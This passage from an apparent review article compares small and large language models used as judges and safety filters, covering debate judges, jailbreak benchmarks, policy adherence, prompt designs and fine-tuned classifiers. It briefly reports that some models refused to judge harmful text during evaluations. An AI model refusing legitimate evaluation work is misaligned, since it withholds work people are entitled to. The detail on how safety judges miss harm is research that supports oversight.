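A company can also spend more on a judge by letting it reason before it answers. SLMJury compared reasoned verdicts with quick ones, which were limited to ten tokens, for 13 of its judges. The other three always reason at length and would have reached the limit before giving a verdict. Of the 13 judges, 8 were more accurate on general reasoning when they reasoned first, but 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they answered quickly.

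Reasoning can change an individual model's score substantially. It raised Qwen3-4B from 71% to 95% on the pronoun questions but lowered Qwen2.5-3B from 91% to 80% on MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems. Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps little with mathematical answers because they either match the key or do not. Working out what a pronoun refers to is harder to do in ten tokens.

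Much of this is not visible in the overall averages, which do not weight the eight collections equally. Larger collections seem to count for more. Reasoning raises Qwen3-4B's reported average by a quarter of a point. With equal weights, the gain would be 4.5 points, from 85.2% to 89.7%, which is within a point of Phi-4's score in its better setting.

Reasoning can also make up for a model's weaknesses. When limited to ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was 96% accurate on mathematics and 59% on general reasoning. Laddha and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the model is a specialist, possibly because it was trained heavily on mathematics. But when the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 94% on mathematics and 80% on general reasoning. Much of the gap therefore came from the ten-token limit, and a company that had tested this judge only on quick verdicts would have rejected it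 too soon.

The extra accuracy from reasoning has to justify its cost. Laddha and colleagues estimate that a quick verdict on mathematics can be nearly 800 times cheaper than a reasoned one. This is an upper limit, because they leave out the cost of reading the prompt and assume that the reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens. If the prompt has 500 tokens and written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, the quick verdict is about 75 times cheaper. The saving is smaller for long documents.

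### Votes, debates and personas

Combining small judges was a poor substitute for a better judge. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges. The best panel was 89.61% accurate, 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone, but needed three times as many model runs. The worst panel was 88.8% accurate. The researchers conclude that the best judges make mostly the same mistakes, as in the studies of shared errors described earlier. Any errors in the program's verdicts would have the same effect, because every judge that read the answer properly would seem to make the same mistake.

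In all seven full-length tests, debate among three judges was less accurate than the strongest of them working alone. The judges first decided separately, then read and criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority verdict was used. With three copies of Qwen3-4B, set to different levels of randomness, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0%. When Qwen3-4B debated two weaker models, accuracy was 84.5%. The researchers argue that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident but wrong judge can lead the others to abandon a right answer. They tested only one form of debate, and others might do better.

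The study also tested personas, which are lines in the instructions that tell the judge what sort of marker to be. Six personas, including "strict", "lenient" and "safety", changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by at most 0.2 percentage points with ten tokens. But the lenient persona, which tells the judge to forgive errors and give partial credit, lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 76.6%. The strict persona lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned first, because its reasoning began to cast doubt on correct answers.

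Laddha and colleagues warn that longer reasoning can make judges more sensitive to personas, but their results are mixed. Reasoning increased the spread between personas for three of the five judges and reduced it for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The personas were also a mild test, because they appeared in the judge's own instructions, which a company controls. They do not show how a judge reacts when it is judging text written to influence it. However, if a company adds a sentence asking its filter to be lenient, perhaps to reduce false alarms, that sentence could change far more verdicts than intended with some small judges.

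### Rating writing without a key

Size matters more when a judge has to rate the quality of a text. Laddha and colleagues had all 16 judges score 1,600 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and fluency, and compared the scores with those of human experts. For 80 conversations based on the MT-Bench questions, they compared the judges' scores with those of two much larger models. In the Qwen 3 family, the effect of size differed widely between tasks.

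| Qwen 3 judge | Checking answers, after reasoning | Summaries, rank correlation with people | Conversations, rank correlation with larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 76.4% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 4 billion | 87.8% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 8 billion | 87.4% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 14 billion | 87.9% | 0.49 | 0.55 |

A judge with 1.7 billion parameters could check answers nearly as well as one with 14 billion, but its ratings of summaries barely correlated with people's. Even Phi-4, the best judge of summaries, had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.52. When the researchers reduced the scores to two classes, good (4 or above) and not good, Phi-4's kappa was 0.40. The judges' ratings agreed with people's most on coherence and least on fluency, where the best eight judges had correlations between about 0.24 and 0.42.

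Phi-4 ranked first at checking answers and rating summaries, but ninth at rating conversations, with a correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a model of the same size that always reasons at length, ranked first on the conversations, with a correlation of 0.57. Laddha and colleagues conclude that checking answers and rating conversations require different abilities, and that reasoning helps with the latter.

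That may be right, but the result shows only that Phi-4 disagreed with two larger models. Those models also reason before they answer, so they may just grade conversations the way Phi-4-Reasoning does. On the summaries, where human judgments were the standard, Phi-4 was slightly ahead of its reasoning version. Eighty conversations are a small sample, so differences of a few hundredths between judges mean little.

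Tiwari compared two judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters with people on a wider range of writing, and the agreement was weaker still. Nine annotators scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100. The questions covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The ordinary correlation with the annotators' average was 0.275 for Llama-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge scored every answer three times. Llama agreed less with people but was more self-consistent, giving exactly the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, compared with 92% for Qwen.

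The two judges also agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.53) more than with the annotators. A company that had compared the judges only with each other would have overestimated how reliable they were. Both scored too generously, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 10.

The judges' performance varied widely by subject. Both did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. On reasoning and writing, neither exceeded 0.16. On mathematics, Qwen reached 0.51 and Llama 0.03. Each subject had only 60 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the low correlations on writing are consistent with the weak results on summaries.

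Tiwari's correlations are probably lower than the same judges would achieve on modern text. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a very weak model by current standards, and half of them were 77 characters or shorter. If most of the answers were poor, they differed little in quality, which lowers a correlation. However, the annotators had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is unusually high for separate ratings on a 100-point scale. The study is better evidence that self-consistency differs from agreement with people than of how well small judges work today.

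*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches with human ratings. The speeches were about 600 words long, and fifteen experienced annotators had scored each one from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. People wrote 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced or assembled the rest. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters consistently did worse than larger ones.

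Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the ranking of judges depended on the measure. The versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on kappa with individual annotators, and the 72-billion version agreed with annotators slightly better than they agreed with one another. Larger models generally did better on rank correlation with the average of all 15 annotators, although o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models at the time, did poorly. Sternlicht and colleagues consider this correlation more reliable than kappa because pairs of annotators had few speeches in common.

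Kappa and rank correlation differ because larger judges ranked the speeches more as people did but gave them lower scores. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. This difference in scores lowers kappa but does not affect rank correlation.

A company that replaced its judge with a larger, harsher one might therefore send many more harmless replies to its reviewers, even though the new judge ranked replies better. It would have to reset its review threshold using new human labels.

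Asking for an explanation before the score slightly improved most of the larger judges but made some of the smaller ones worse. Part of the decline may have come from small models failing to give their score in the required format, which the company can at least detect.

### Borderline cases

Averages over easy and hard items can hide what a company gives up by choosing the cheapest model. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) compared the Nano, Mini and full-size versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as judges. Models wrote the user's next message in a conversation, and the judge decided whether it was a genuine response to the preceding messages. The task resembles judging harm in that the answer is yes or no, there is no answer key, and most items belong to the same class.

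On 7,815 ordinary items, Nano and Mini gave the same verdict 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. On a set of 965 harder items, Nano's agreement with the full model fell to 73%, with a kappa of 0.37, while Mini and the full model agreed on 91%, with a kappa of 0.72. Nano clearly erred toward leniency, accepting 38% of the harder items as genuine, compared with 22% for Mini and 18% for the full model.

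Human verdicts confirmed that Nano was the weakest. AI researchers labelled two sets of 100 items without knowing what any judge had decided.

| Judge | Ordinary items: agreement with people | Kappa | Harder items: agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79% | 0.35 | 67% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 94% | 0.77 | 87% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | not reported | 77% | 0.48 |

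Mini's lead over the full model on the harder items is less surprising given how the researchers chose them. They built that set partly from yes-or-no items on which Nano and the full model had disagreed. One of those two judges had to be wrong on each such item, while Mini could be right on all of them. The comparison between Mini and Nano on ordinary items does not have this problem, and there Mini, the larger of the two, had more than double Nano's kappa.

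Shekkizhar and colleagues concluded that Nano was good enough for large sweeps that look for broad trends, but they used Mini for their published results. The choice of judge affected some models' results much more than others. Nano classified 43% of the messages that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote on one set of conversations as genuine responses, while Mini classified only 16% that way. The figures for the Qwen models hardly changed. Nano would therefore have ranked gpt-oss-120b too high. Fiedler likewise found, when judges compared two chatbots, that a judge's error rates can depend on which chatbot wrote the text.

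### Where size stops helping

A larger judge may not help at all on some questions. Laddha and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, JudgeBench, on which GPT-4o was close to random at choosing between difficult pairs of answers. Models have improved greatly since then, but a newer test suggests that some judgments are still too difficult for even the largest models.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, so these should be fairly clear cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give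 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the strongest models at general tasks.

Ninety-two pairs are too few to tell these models apart reliably. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and a model that guessed would score at least 60% roughly one time in 25. The gap between the models and people is easier to see, since Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice 77% of the time.

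The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with one another. It rose to 68% after they had talked through their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the choices made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it further. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. The models did not discuss the proposals with one another. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used few tokens and could not search the web.

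Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. There was some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

The models do not lack research skill in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the compute. In that test, a model sees the outcome of each experiment and can adjust its approach, whereas a model judging proposals gets no such feedback.

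The value of a larger judge therefore depends on the task. For checking answers against a reference, a good model with about 4 billion parameters achieves most of the available accuracy, and a company would usually gain more by choosing the right model family than by paying for a larger model. For rating writing and deciding borderline cases, a larger model is often worth paying for, at least up to the middle of a commercial model range. For judgments like those in *TASTE*, none of the models tested can safely replace an expert.

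Safety filtering probably falls mostly among the tasks that require borderline judgments. Many harmful requests are obvious, but there is no answer key, and a written policy always leaves cases that reasonable people would decide differently. None of these experiments used labels for harm, so they cannot show how large a safety judge has to be.

These experiments give a company a reason to check whether a small judge is too lenient or too strict. Tiwari's two judges scored answers too high, and GPT-5.4 Nano accepted too many messages as genuine. A small safety judge that errs in the same way will pass harmful replies as acceptable. But if it tends to answer "yes" too readily and is asked whether a reply is harmful, it will flag too many replies. A larger model could correct either kind of error, but in a cascade that passes on only flagged replies, it can correct only the false alarms.

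## Experiments on prompts and written safety policies

Rewriting a judge's instructions costs almost nothing, so a company will usually try it before paying for a larger model. New instructions can improve a small judge a lot, but the detailed prompts that help large models often do little for small ones. Many judges also keep applying the rules they learned in training even when their prompt contains a different policy.

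### Five prompt designs

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models with five prompt designs. The set included models from under a billion to 70 billion parameters, as well as commercial models such as GPT-4o. Each model gave yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items in eight tasks. Six tasks covered unwanted content, such as illegal advice, personal data or text that could damage a brand. In the other two, the model judged whether two statements meant the same thing or whether an answer was true according to a reference.

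| Design | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Basic, verdict first | A verdict based on a short definition, then an explanation |
| Basic | The same, with the explanation before the verdict |
| Detailed criteria | An explanation and a verdict based on written rules |
| Chain of thought | The same as detailed criteria, with worked examples added |
| Self-assessment | The judge's own answer to the user, a comparison with the chatbot's answer, a check for errors, then a verdict |

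The chain-of-thought prompt differs from the detailed one only in its worked examples, although "chain of thought" usually means step-by-step reasoning. A model writes one word after another, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot influence it. The verdict-first prompt did slightly worse on average, especially with smaller models.

Software has to read a judge's verdict, so Biskupski and Kleber first checked whether each model could give one in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. They kept the 30 models that did so in at least 90% of their responses to 15 test items. The seven they dropped all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro also made formatting errors, but the researchers adjusted their software to tolerate them because they did not want to exclude such a strong model so early. Some of the small models might have passed with the same adjustment.

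Next, they measured accuracy on about 30 items per task. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To pass, models with up to 9 billion parameters needed an average F1 of 0.85 across the five prompts, while larger and commercial models needed more than 0.9. The researchers set a lower threshold for small models because they are cheaper and faster, but Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer that passed. The researchers excluded a few larger models for other reasons. Content filters kept o1 and two other OpenAI reasoning models from judging harmful items, and Phi-4, the most accurate judge in SLMJury, was too slow for the accuracy it offered.

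Twelve models and three prompts advanced to testing on the full set of items. GPT-4o scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96 using the prompt with worked examples. Models with 32 billion parameters or more also did best with the longer prompts, especially the one with examples. Most smaller open-weight models did better with the basic prompt or the detailed rules alone, with neither consistently better than the other. Size does not fully explain this pattern, since Qwen2.5 14B did best with the examples and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

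The earlier cut may have been too strict, because the best prompt depends on the model. Averaging over five prompts lowers the score of a model that works well with only one of them, even though a company would use only that one.

Longer prompts also made some verdicts unreadable. With the prompt that included examples, models with up to 32 billion parameters gave a readable verdict on jailbreaks only 74% to 85% of the time. Some models, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to judge harmful text. The F1 scores seem to count only usable verdicts, but a live filter also has to handle messages without one. Passing them could let harmful text through, while blocking them could cause false alarms.

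The study provides stronger evidence that models need different prompts than it does about how accurate any of them is. One person labelled all the items, so a judge that classifies a borderline case differently from that person is marked wrong. Some tasks also have very few items. A judge that gets 30 of the 34 jailbreak items right could have a true accuracy from about 73% to 97%. Because the pass marks differed, a small model among the final twelve does not necessarily perform as well as the large ones.

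The researchers also balanced the labels, so about half of the items in each task are positive. A judge with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.94 on such a set, but only 0.08 if 0.1% of messages were harmful. The models tested are also fairly old. They do not include Qwen3, whose 4-billion-parameter version did well in SLMJury, so the result may not apply to newer models of that size.

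Over five runs, each of the twelve finalists gave the same verdicts at least 95.5% of the time, and the choice of prompt changed this by less than half a percentage point. The explanations were less reliable. Biskupski and Kleber rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's explanations as high quality, but only 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's, which were sometimes too general or did not fit the verdict. In one example, the small model wrote that a reply about stealing artwork did not completely avoid giving information that people could misuse, then labelled it "not illegal". Such explanations could mislead a reviewer who relies on them to check verdicts quickly.

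When Biskupski and Kleber showed six models their own earlier verdicts and explanations and told them to correct any errors, nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate. GPT-4o lost only 0.01 in F1, and the largest losses were for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

### A debate between copies of a small model

Giving copies of a model opposing roles worked much better. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a judge in which a critic attacks a chatbot's reply, a defender answers the critic, and a third copy decides.

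They tested it on HAJailBench, their own set of 11,100 human-labeled replies from 11 chatbot configurations. The prompts asked for 100 kinds of harmful help, either openly or through one of 11 jailbreak methods. An annotator scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 10, and two model judges, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, also scored it. If the highest and lowest of these three scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored the reply without seeing the models' scores.

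This procedure saves work, but it probably favours GPT-4o when that model is later tested as a judge, because nobody rechecked a label if the person and both models had made the same mistake.

The debate judge works in four steps:

1. It marks very short replies and plain refusals as safe, and a model checks the rest for less obvious refusals.
2. It removes text that only repeats the request, along with stray symbols that some jailbreaks produce. It then picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case.
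3. The critic points out possible harm and proposes a risk level. The defender offers more innocent readings and proposes its own level. They continue for up to three rounds but stop early if they agree or start repeating themselves.
4. The deciding copy reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10, which the system converts into a verdict of safe or unsafe.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Cost per million verdicts |
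|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 | $903 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate | 0.73 | $413 |
| Qwen3-8B, three rounds of debate | 0.65 | $405 |
| Qwen3-4B, three rounds of debate | 0.64 | $267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three rounds of debate | 0.52 | $162 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | $124 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate or other preparation | 0.52 | $60 |

The costs use prices from the summer of 2025, and the figure for Qwen3-4B is based on the price of a similar model. The debate brought Qwen3-14B close to GPT-4o for 46% of the cost, but it also more than tripled the small model's cost.

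Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what produced the gain. Screening, cleaning and choosing aspects raised kappa only from 0.52 to 0.57. One round of debate then raised it to 0.70, which was most of the gain from debating. Two rounds gave 0.71 and three gave 0.73, while a fourth and fifth lowered it slightly. A company on a tight budget could stop after one round. Leaving out the five aspects but keeping the debate lowered kappa by only 0.01.

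The researchers used the same items to choose three rounds and to report the result, but the gain is too large for that choice to explain. On a separate set of items from an earlier system, JailJudge, the debate judge reached a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for JailJudge itself.

Speed is a bigger practical problem. The critic and defender may take turns writing six arguments before the verdict, which is too slow for most filters that run while a user waits. The method is better suited to safety tests or to rechecking replies that a quick judge has flagged. For either use, a company would also need to know how many of the errors are misses and how many are false alarms, which kappa does not show.

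### Why debate helped here and hurt in SLMJury

In SLMJury, by contrast, debate lowered accuracy, which Laddha and colleagues attribute to the task. Their explanation is plausible, because whether a reply gives real help with a crime is much easier to argue about than whether two numbers match. Their judges also had less to gain from debate, because the best were already accurate alone.

But the task cannot be the whole explanation. JailJudge also uses several copies of a model, which vote instead of taking sides. On HAJailBench, JailJudge with Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of 0.55, slightly below the same model's score with no debate, although it cost as much as the full debate. The self-review that failed for Biskupski and Kleber was also mostly about harmful content. So extra calls to a small model do not by themselves improve its judgments of harm.

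The roles are a more likely cause. In SLMJury, all three judges had the same job and their votes settled the verdict, so one confident mistake could spread. In Lin and colleagues' debate, a critic and a defender must argue different sides, and a separate copy of the model decides. A bad argument does less damage there because the deciding copy also reads the reply to it.

The benefit of debate may also come partly from writing more before deciding. Laddha and colleagues compared debate with a judge that could already reason for thousands of words, but Lin and colleagues did not test a single judge that used as much computation as the debate.

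Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *CourtGuard*. Their system also has an attacker, a defender and a judge, and they compared it with single judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. Across eight safety test sets, the debate raised the average accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 85% to 87%, while Llama 3 70B reached 86% with both methods. On another set, with replies to nine kinds of attack, the debate raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 92%. But JailJudge also reached 92% with the same model, so opposing roles were not necessary for that result.

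Both models are above the 14-billion-parameter limit for small models, so opposing roles may matter more for weaker judges. To settle the question, researchers would have to run both kinds of debate on both tasks, alongside a single judge that writes as much text as a debate. Until then, a company should compare debate with a single reasoning judge on its own material before paying for the extra calls.

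### Whether judges follow the policy in their prompt

Editing a judge's safety policy is useful only if its verdicts change to match. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges adapt to such edits in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They used 13 judges, from the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2, including three fine-tuned for safety. The test material was in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. The researchers excluded GPT-5 nano and Llama 3 8B because too many of those models' verdicts were unreadable.

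Besides marking each prompt as safe or unsafe, annotators recorded which sensitive subject it touched, if any, and whether it only gave or sought neutral information. With these labels, the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any policy built from those subjects without having people label the prompts again.

They gave the judges five policies:

- no policy at all;
- a standard policy, similar to those of the large AI companies, which allows neutral information about sensitive subjects;
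- an altered policy under which anything about self-harm is safe and anything about sex is unsafe;
- a stricter policy under which any mention of a sensitive subject is unsafe, even a question about where to find help;
- an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe.

Giving the judges the standard policy instead of no policy changed their accuracy by at most about two percentage points, presumably because they had learned similar rules in training. An ordinary benchmark therefore cannot show whether a judge has used its policy.

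Under the altered and stricter policies, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average on the set in four languages other than English, when more than 15% should have changed. Even if every change was correct, they were wrong on about two thirds of the items these policies were meant to affect. Their average accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, where guessing gives 50%, fell from 67% under the standard policy to 58% under the altered one and 54% under the stricter one.

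Most judges had no such trouble with ball sports. They were over 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless subjects, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model, both fine-tuned, did noticeably worse. This agrees with Biskupski and Kleber, who gave five specialised judges their own criteria. All five did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B with the basic prompt, although one, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was trained for.

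Alloula and colleagues explain the results in terms of prior beliefs. A judge first identifies a message's topic and severity, then decides whether they make the message unsafe. Training gives it strong prior beliefs about the second step. For example, if training has left a judge with odds of 99 to 1 that a kind of message is unsafe, and a new policy counts as evidence of 20 to 1 that it is safe, the judge should still call the message unsafe, at odds of about 5 to 1. If it had started from even odds, the same evidence would have made it 95% sure that the message was safe. These numbers are illustrative, since the study did not measure the judges' beliefs directly.

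To test this account, the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort messages into classes "1" and "2", keeping the content of the definitions the same. Under the standard policy, accuracy hardly changed. Under the two changed policies, the judges adapted more than twice as much as they had with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", though still less than they should have.

That is good evidence that the word "unsafe" triggers rules learned in training, but the new prompt also differed in its wording. The original version defined high and low severity for each subject and then classified high severity as unsafe. The version with numbers directly specified which messages belonged in which class. Some of the improvement may have come from this plainer wording.

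Changing more verdicts did not always make the judges more accurate. The numbered classes raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons between policies and data sets. But when the judges applied the stricter policy to chatbot replies in the four languages, accuracy fell from 68% to 49%, no better than guessing. A company could try neutral labels with little effort, but it should check the results against human verdicts.

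One result does not fit the account well. The researchers also applied the ball-sports policy to the prompts in the four languages, many of which were truly harmful. None mentioned sports, so the correct verdict was always "safe". Most judges gave that verdict every time, so their training did not stop them from passing openly harmful prompts. Tiny Aya, Nemotron and the Claude models made mistakes on more than 15% of the prompts. Perhaps a judge falls back on trained rules mainly when a policy covers the same subjects as those rules and changes only some details, as real company policies usually do.

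How well a judge adapted was unrelated to its accuracy under the standard policy. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Too few small models were tested to tell whether size affects adaptability. A company with unusual rules should therefore collect messages on which its policy and a standard one disagree, and choose the judge that does best on those.

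### Explaining unfamiliar terms

Judges made more use of information about what a message meant. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that refer to slang or events from after July 2024, the training cutoff for many of the judges. In one prompt, "LeBron" is slang for masturbation. The researchers gave the judges the annotators' short explanation of each term.

The explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%, though the effect ranged from a gain of 0.09 for gpt-oss-20b to a slight loss for Qwen3. With the explanations, Command A and Llama 3.1 70B matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two are weaker than the commercial models but not small, so the result is only a hint that a glossary could do the same for an 8-billion-parameter filter.

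In the other four languages, explanations of regional terms made no consistent difference, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. The judges changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained words that are rare on the web, which supports the idea that they rely on new information mainly when they have no firm expectation. It also suggests that they can miss a new meaning of a common phrase even when it is explained. For example, sports fans use "learn Chinese" to mock players who may soon have to find work in China, but no judge changed its verdict on the prompt containing this phrase after reading the explanation.

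Explanations of the wrong terms did little harm. A company could therefore add a regularly updated list of current slang to its judge's prompt. This would cost far less than retraining the judge, although someone would have to notice the slang first.

### Strict, lenient and reworded policies

Other judges have responded much more strongly to a change of policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four inexpensive models records of AI agents' actions, together with a strict or a lenient version of one policy. The strict version treated any violation as unsafe, while the lenient one required a clear and significant violation. Switching to the lenient version changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 71% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, the lowest and highest shares among the four models. Of the 398 changes, 397 were from unsafe to safe, the correct direction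 for a more lenient policy.

Two differences help reconcile the studies. Weng and colleagues asked for more leniency in general, which a judge can apply without reading the policy closely, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed the rules for particular subjects. Half of the cases in Weng and colleagues' sample were also ambiguous, compared with about a tenth in the original collection, so many verdicts were borderline.

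A change in the expected direction can still be too large. The ambiguous cases were those on which strict and lenient human labels differed. If they also made up half of the 200 cases in this test, about 50% of verdicts should have changed. In that case, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed far too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few.

Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three people confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. The researchers first measured how often each judge changed its verdict when given the identical prompt again, and subtracted that rate. The remaining changes ranged from 1.1% of verdicts for GPT-5.4 mini to 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the start of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts. Irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

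Real changes of policy altered several times as many verdicts as meaningless edits did, so the researchers' figures do not support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to both. But an effect of a few percentage points is serious for a filter. When nearly all traffic is harmless, a rewrite that raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 4% would double the reviewers' work.

A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than it did when it saw the same prompt twice. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its changes were on clear cases under equivalent policies. Most of those changes may be the model's usual inconsistency, which a company could measure and reduce by asking the model more than once.

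Alloula and colleagues found that rewording their prompt left most judges' accuracy unchanged. Individual verdicts can still change when accuracy does not, because some may become wrong while others become right. A company that makes even a cosmetic edit to a policy should therefore compare the individual verdicts from before and after, as well as the overall accuracy.

### Changing the policy without retraining

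CourtGuard is meant to make judges follow whatever policy a company supplies. It cuts the policy documents into short passages and finds those most similar to the chatbot's reply. The attacker and defender then argue, usually for two rounds, and must base their arguments on these passages. The judge scores the reply from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of up to 3 means safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe.

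The policy text seems to matter more than the debate. Suleymanov and colleagues compared a debate based on one safety policy, from the industry group MLCommons, with a baseline that looks up no passages. Across four test sets and two models, the debate's accuracy ranged from 2.0 percentage points lower than the baseline's to 2.3 points higher. Adding OpenAI's usage policies to the same debate raised accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. This is further reason to improve a policy before building a debate around it.

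To test a complete change of subject, the researchers replaced the safety rules with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and had the system judge 100 edits. It judged 90 correctly, as did gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow supplied policies, while the ordinary gpt-oss-20b judged 86 correctly. The difference of four edits could easily be due to chance. The vandalism policy is also more like the ball-sports rule than the altered safety policies, because it hardly conflicts with what a model has learned about harm.

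The system also judged 33 cases under European privacy and copyright law, and a legal expert agreed with 31 of the verdicts. The expert reviewed the system's reasoning and verdicts instead of deciding the cases independently, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

Suleymanov and colleagues describe a better test but did not run it. In their example, a health company allows general wellness advice but forbids diagnoses, while the judge has been trained to treat all medical advice with suspicion. Quoting passages from the company's policy in every argument might help the judge overcome that training. Small judges also face a more basic problem, because CourtGuard requires each model to follow a strict output format, and the researchers found that smaller or weaker models sometimes failed to do so.

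## Experiments on fine-tuned judges

A company that cannot get good enough verdicts by rewriting a prompt can train its judge on labelled examples instead. Fine-tuning can make a model with 0.3 billion parameters perform nearly as well as guard models more than twenty times its size, while responding much faster. But a fine-tuned judge does best on material that resembles its training examples, and it learns the mistakes in their labels, which other models supplied in several recent experiments.

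### How a classifier learns

Training starts with a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. The developer adds examples labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). For each example, the classifier outputs a probability p that it is harmful, and a loss function measures how wrong that was:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives a harmful message a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this for all the examples, usually several times. The developer then chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the classifier flags a message. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and requires no new training.

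Most guard models, including Llama Guard, are decoders. They read text from left to right and generate a verdict one token at a time. An encoder instead processes the whole text in one pass, and its representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. A small final layer then turns the result into a score for each label.

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, argue that encoders are a natural choice for judging harm because they read in both directions. Speed is the clearer advantage, since a decoder has also read the whole message by the time it gives its verdict. A company that uses an encoder gives up written explanations, and an ordinary encoder cannot apply a new policy from its text.

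### Learning from a panel of judges

Jeon and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC fine-tuned two encoders from the Ettin family, with 150 million and 400 million parameters. They collected 9,968 prompts from 14 sources and sent them to 16 chatbots, either directly or within longer conversations that disguised their purpose. This produced 563,216 pairs of prompts and replies.

Seven judges voted on each pair. Two were Llama Guard 3 and 4, and the other five were general-purpose models given prompts, most of which came from published safety benchmarks. A reply counted as harmful if more than half of the judges that returned a verdict flagged it.

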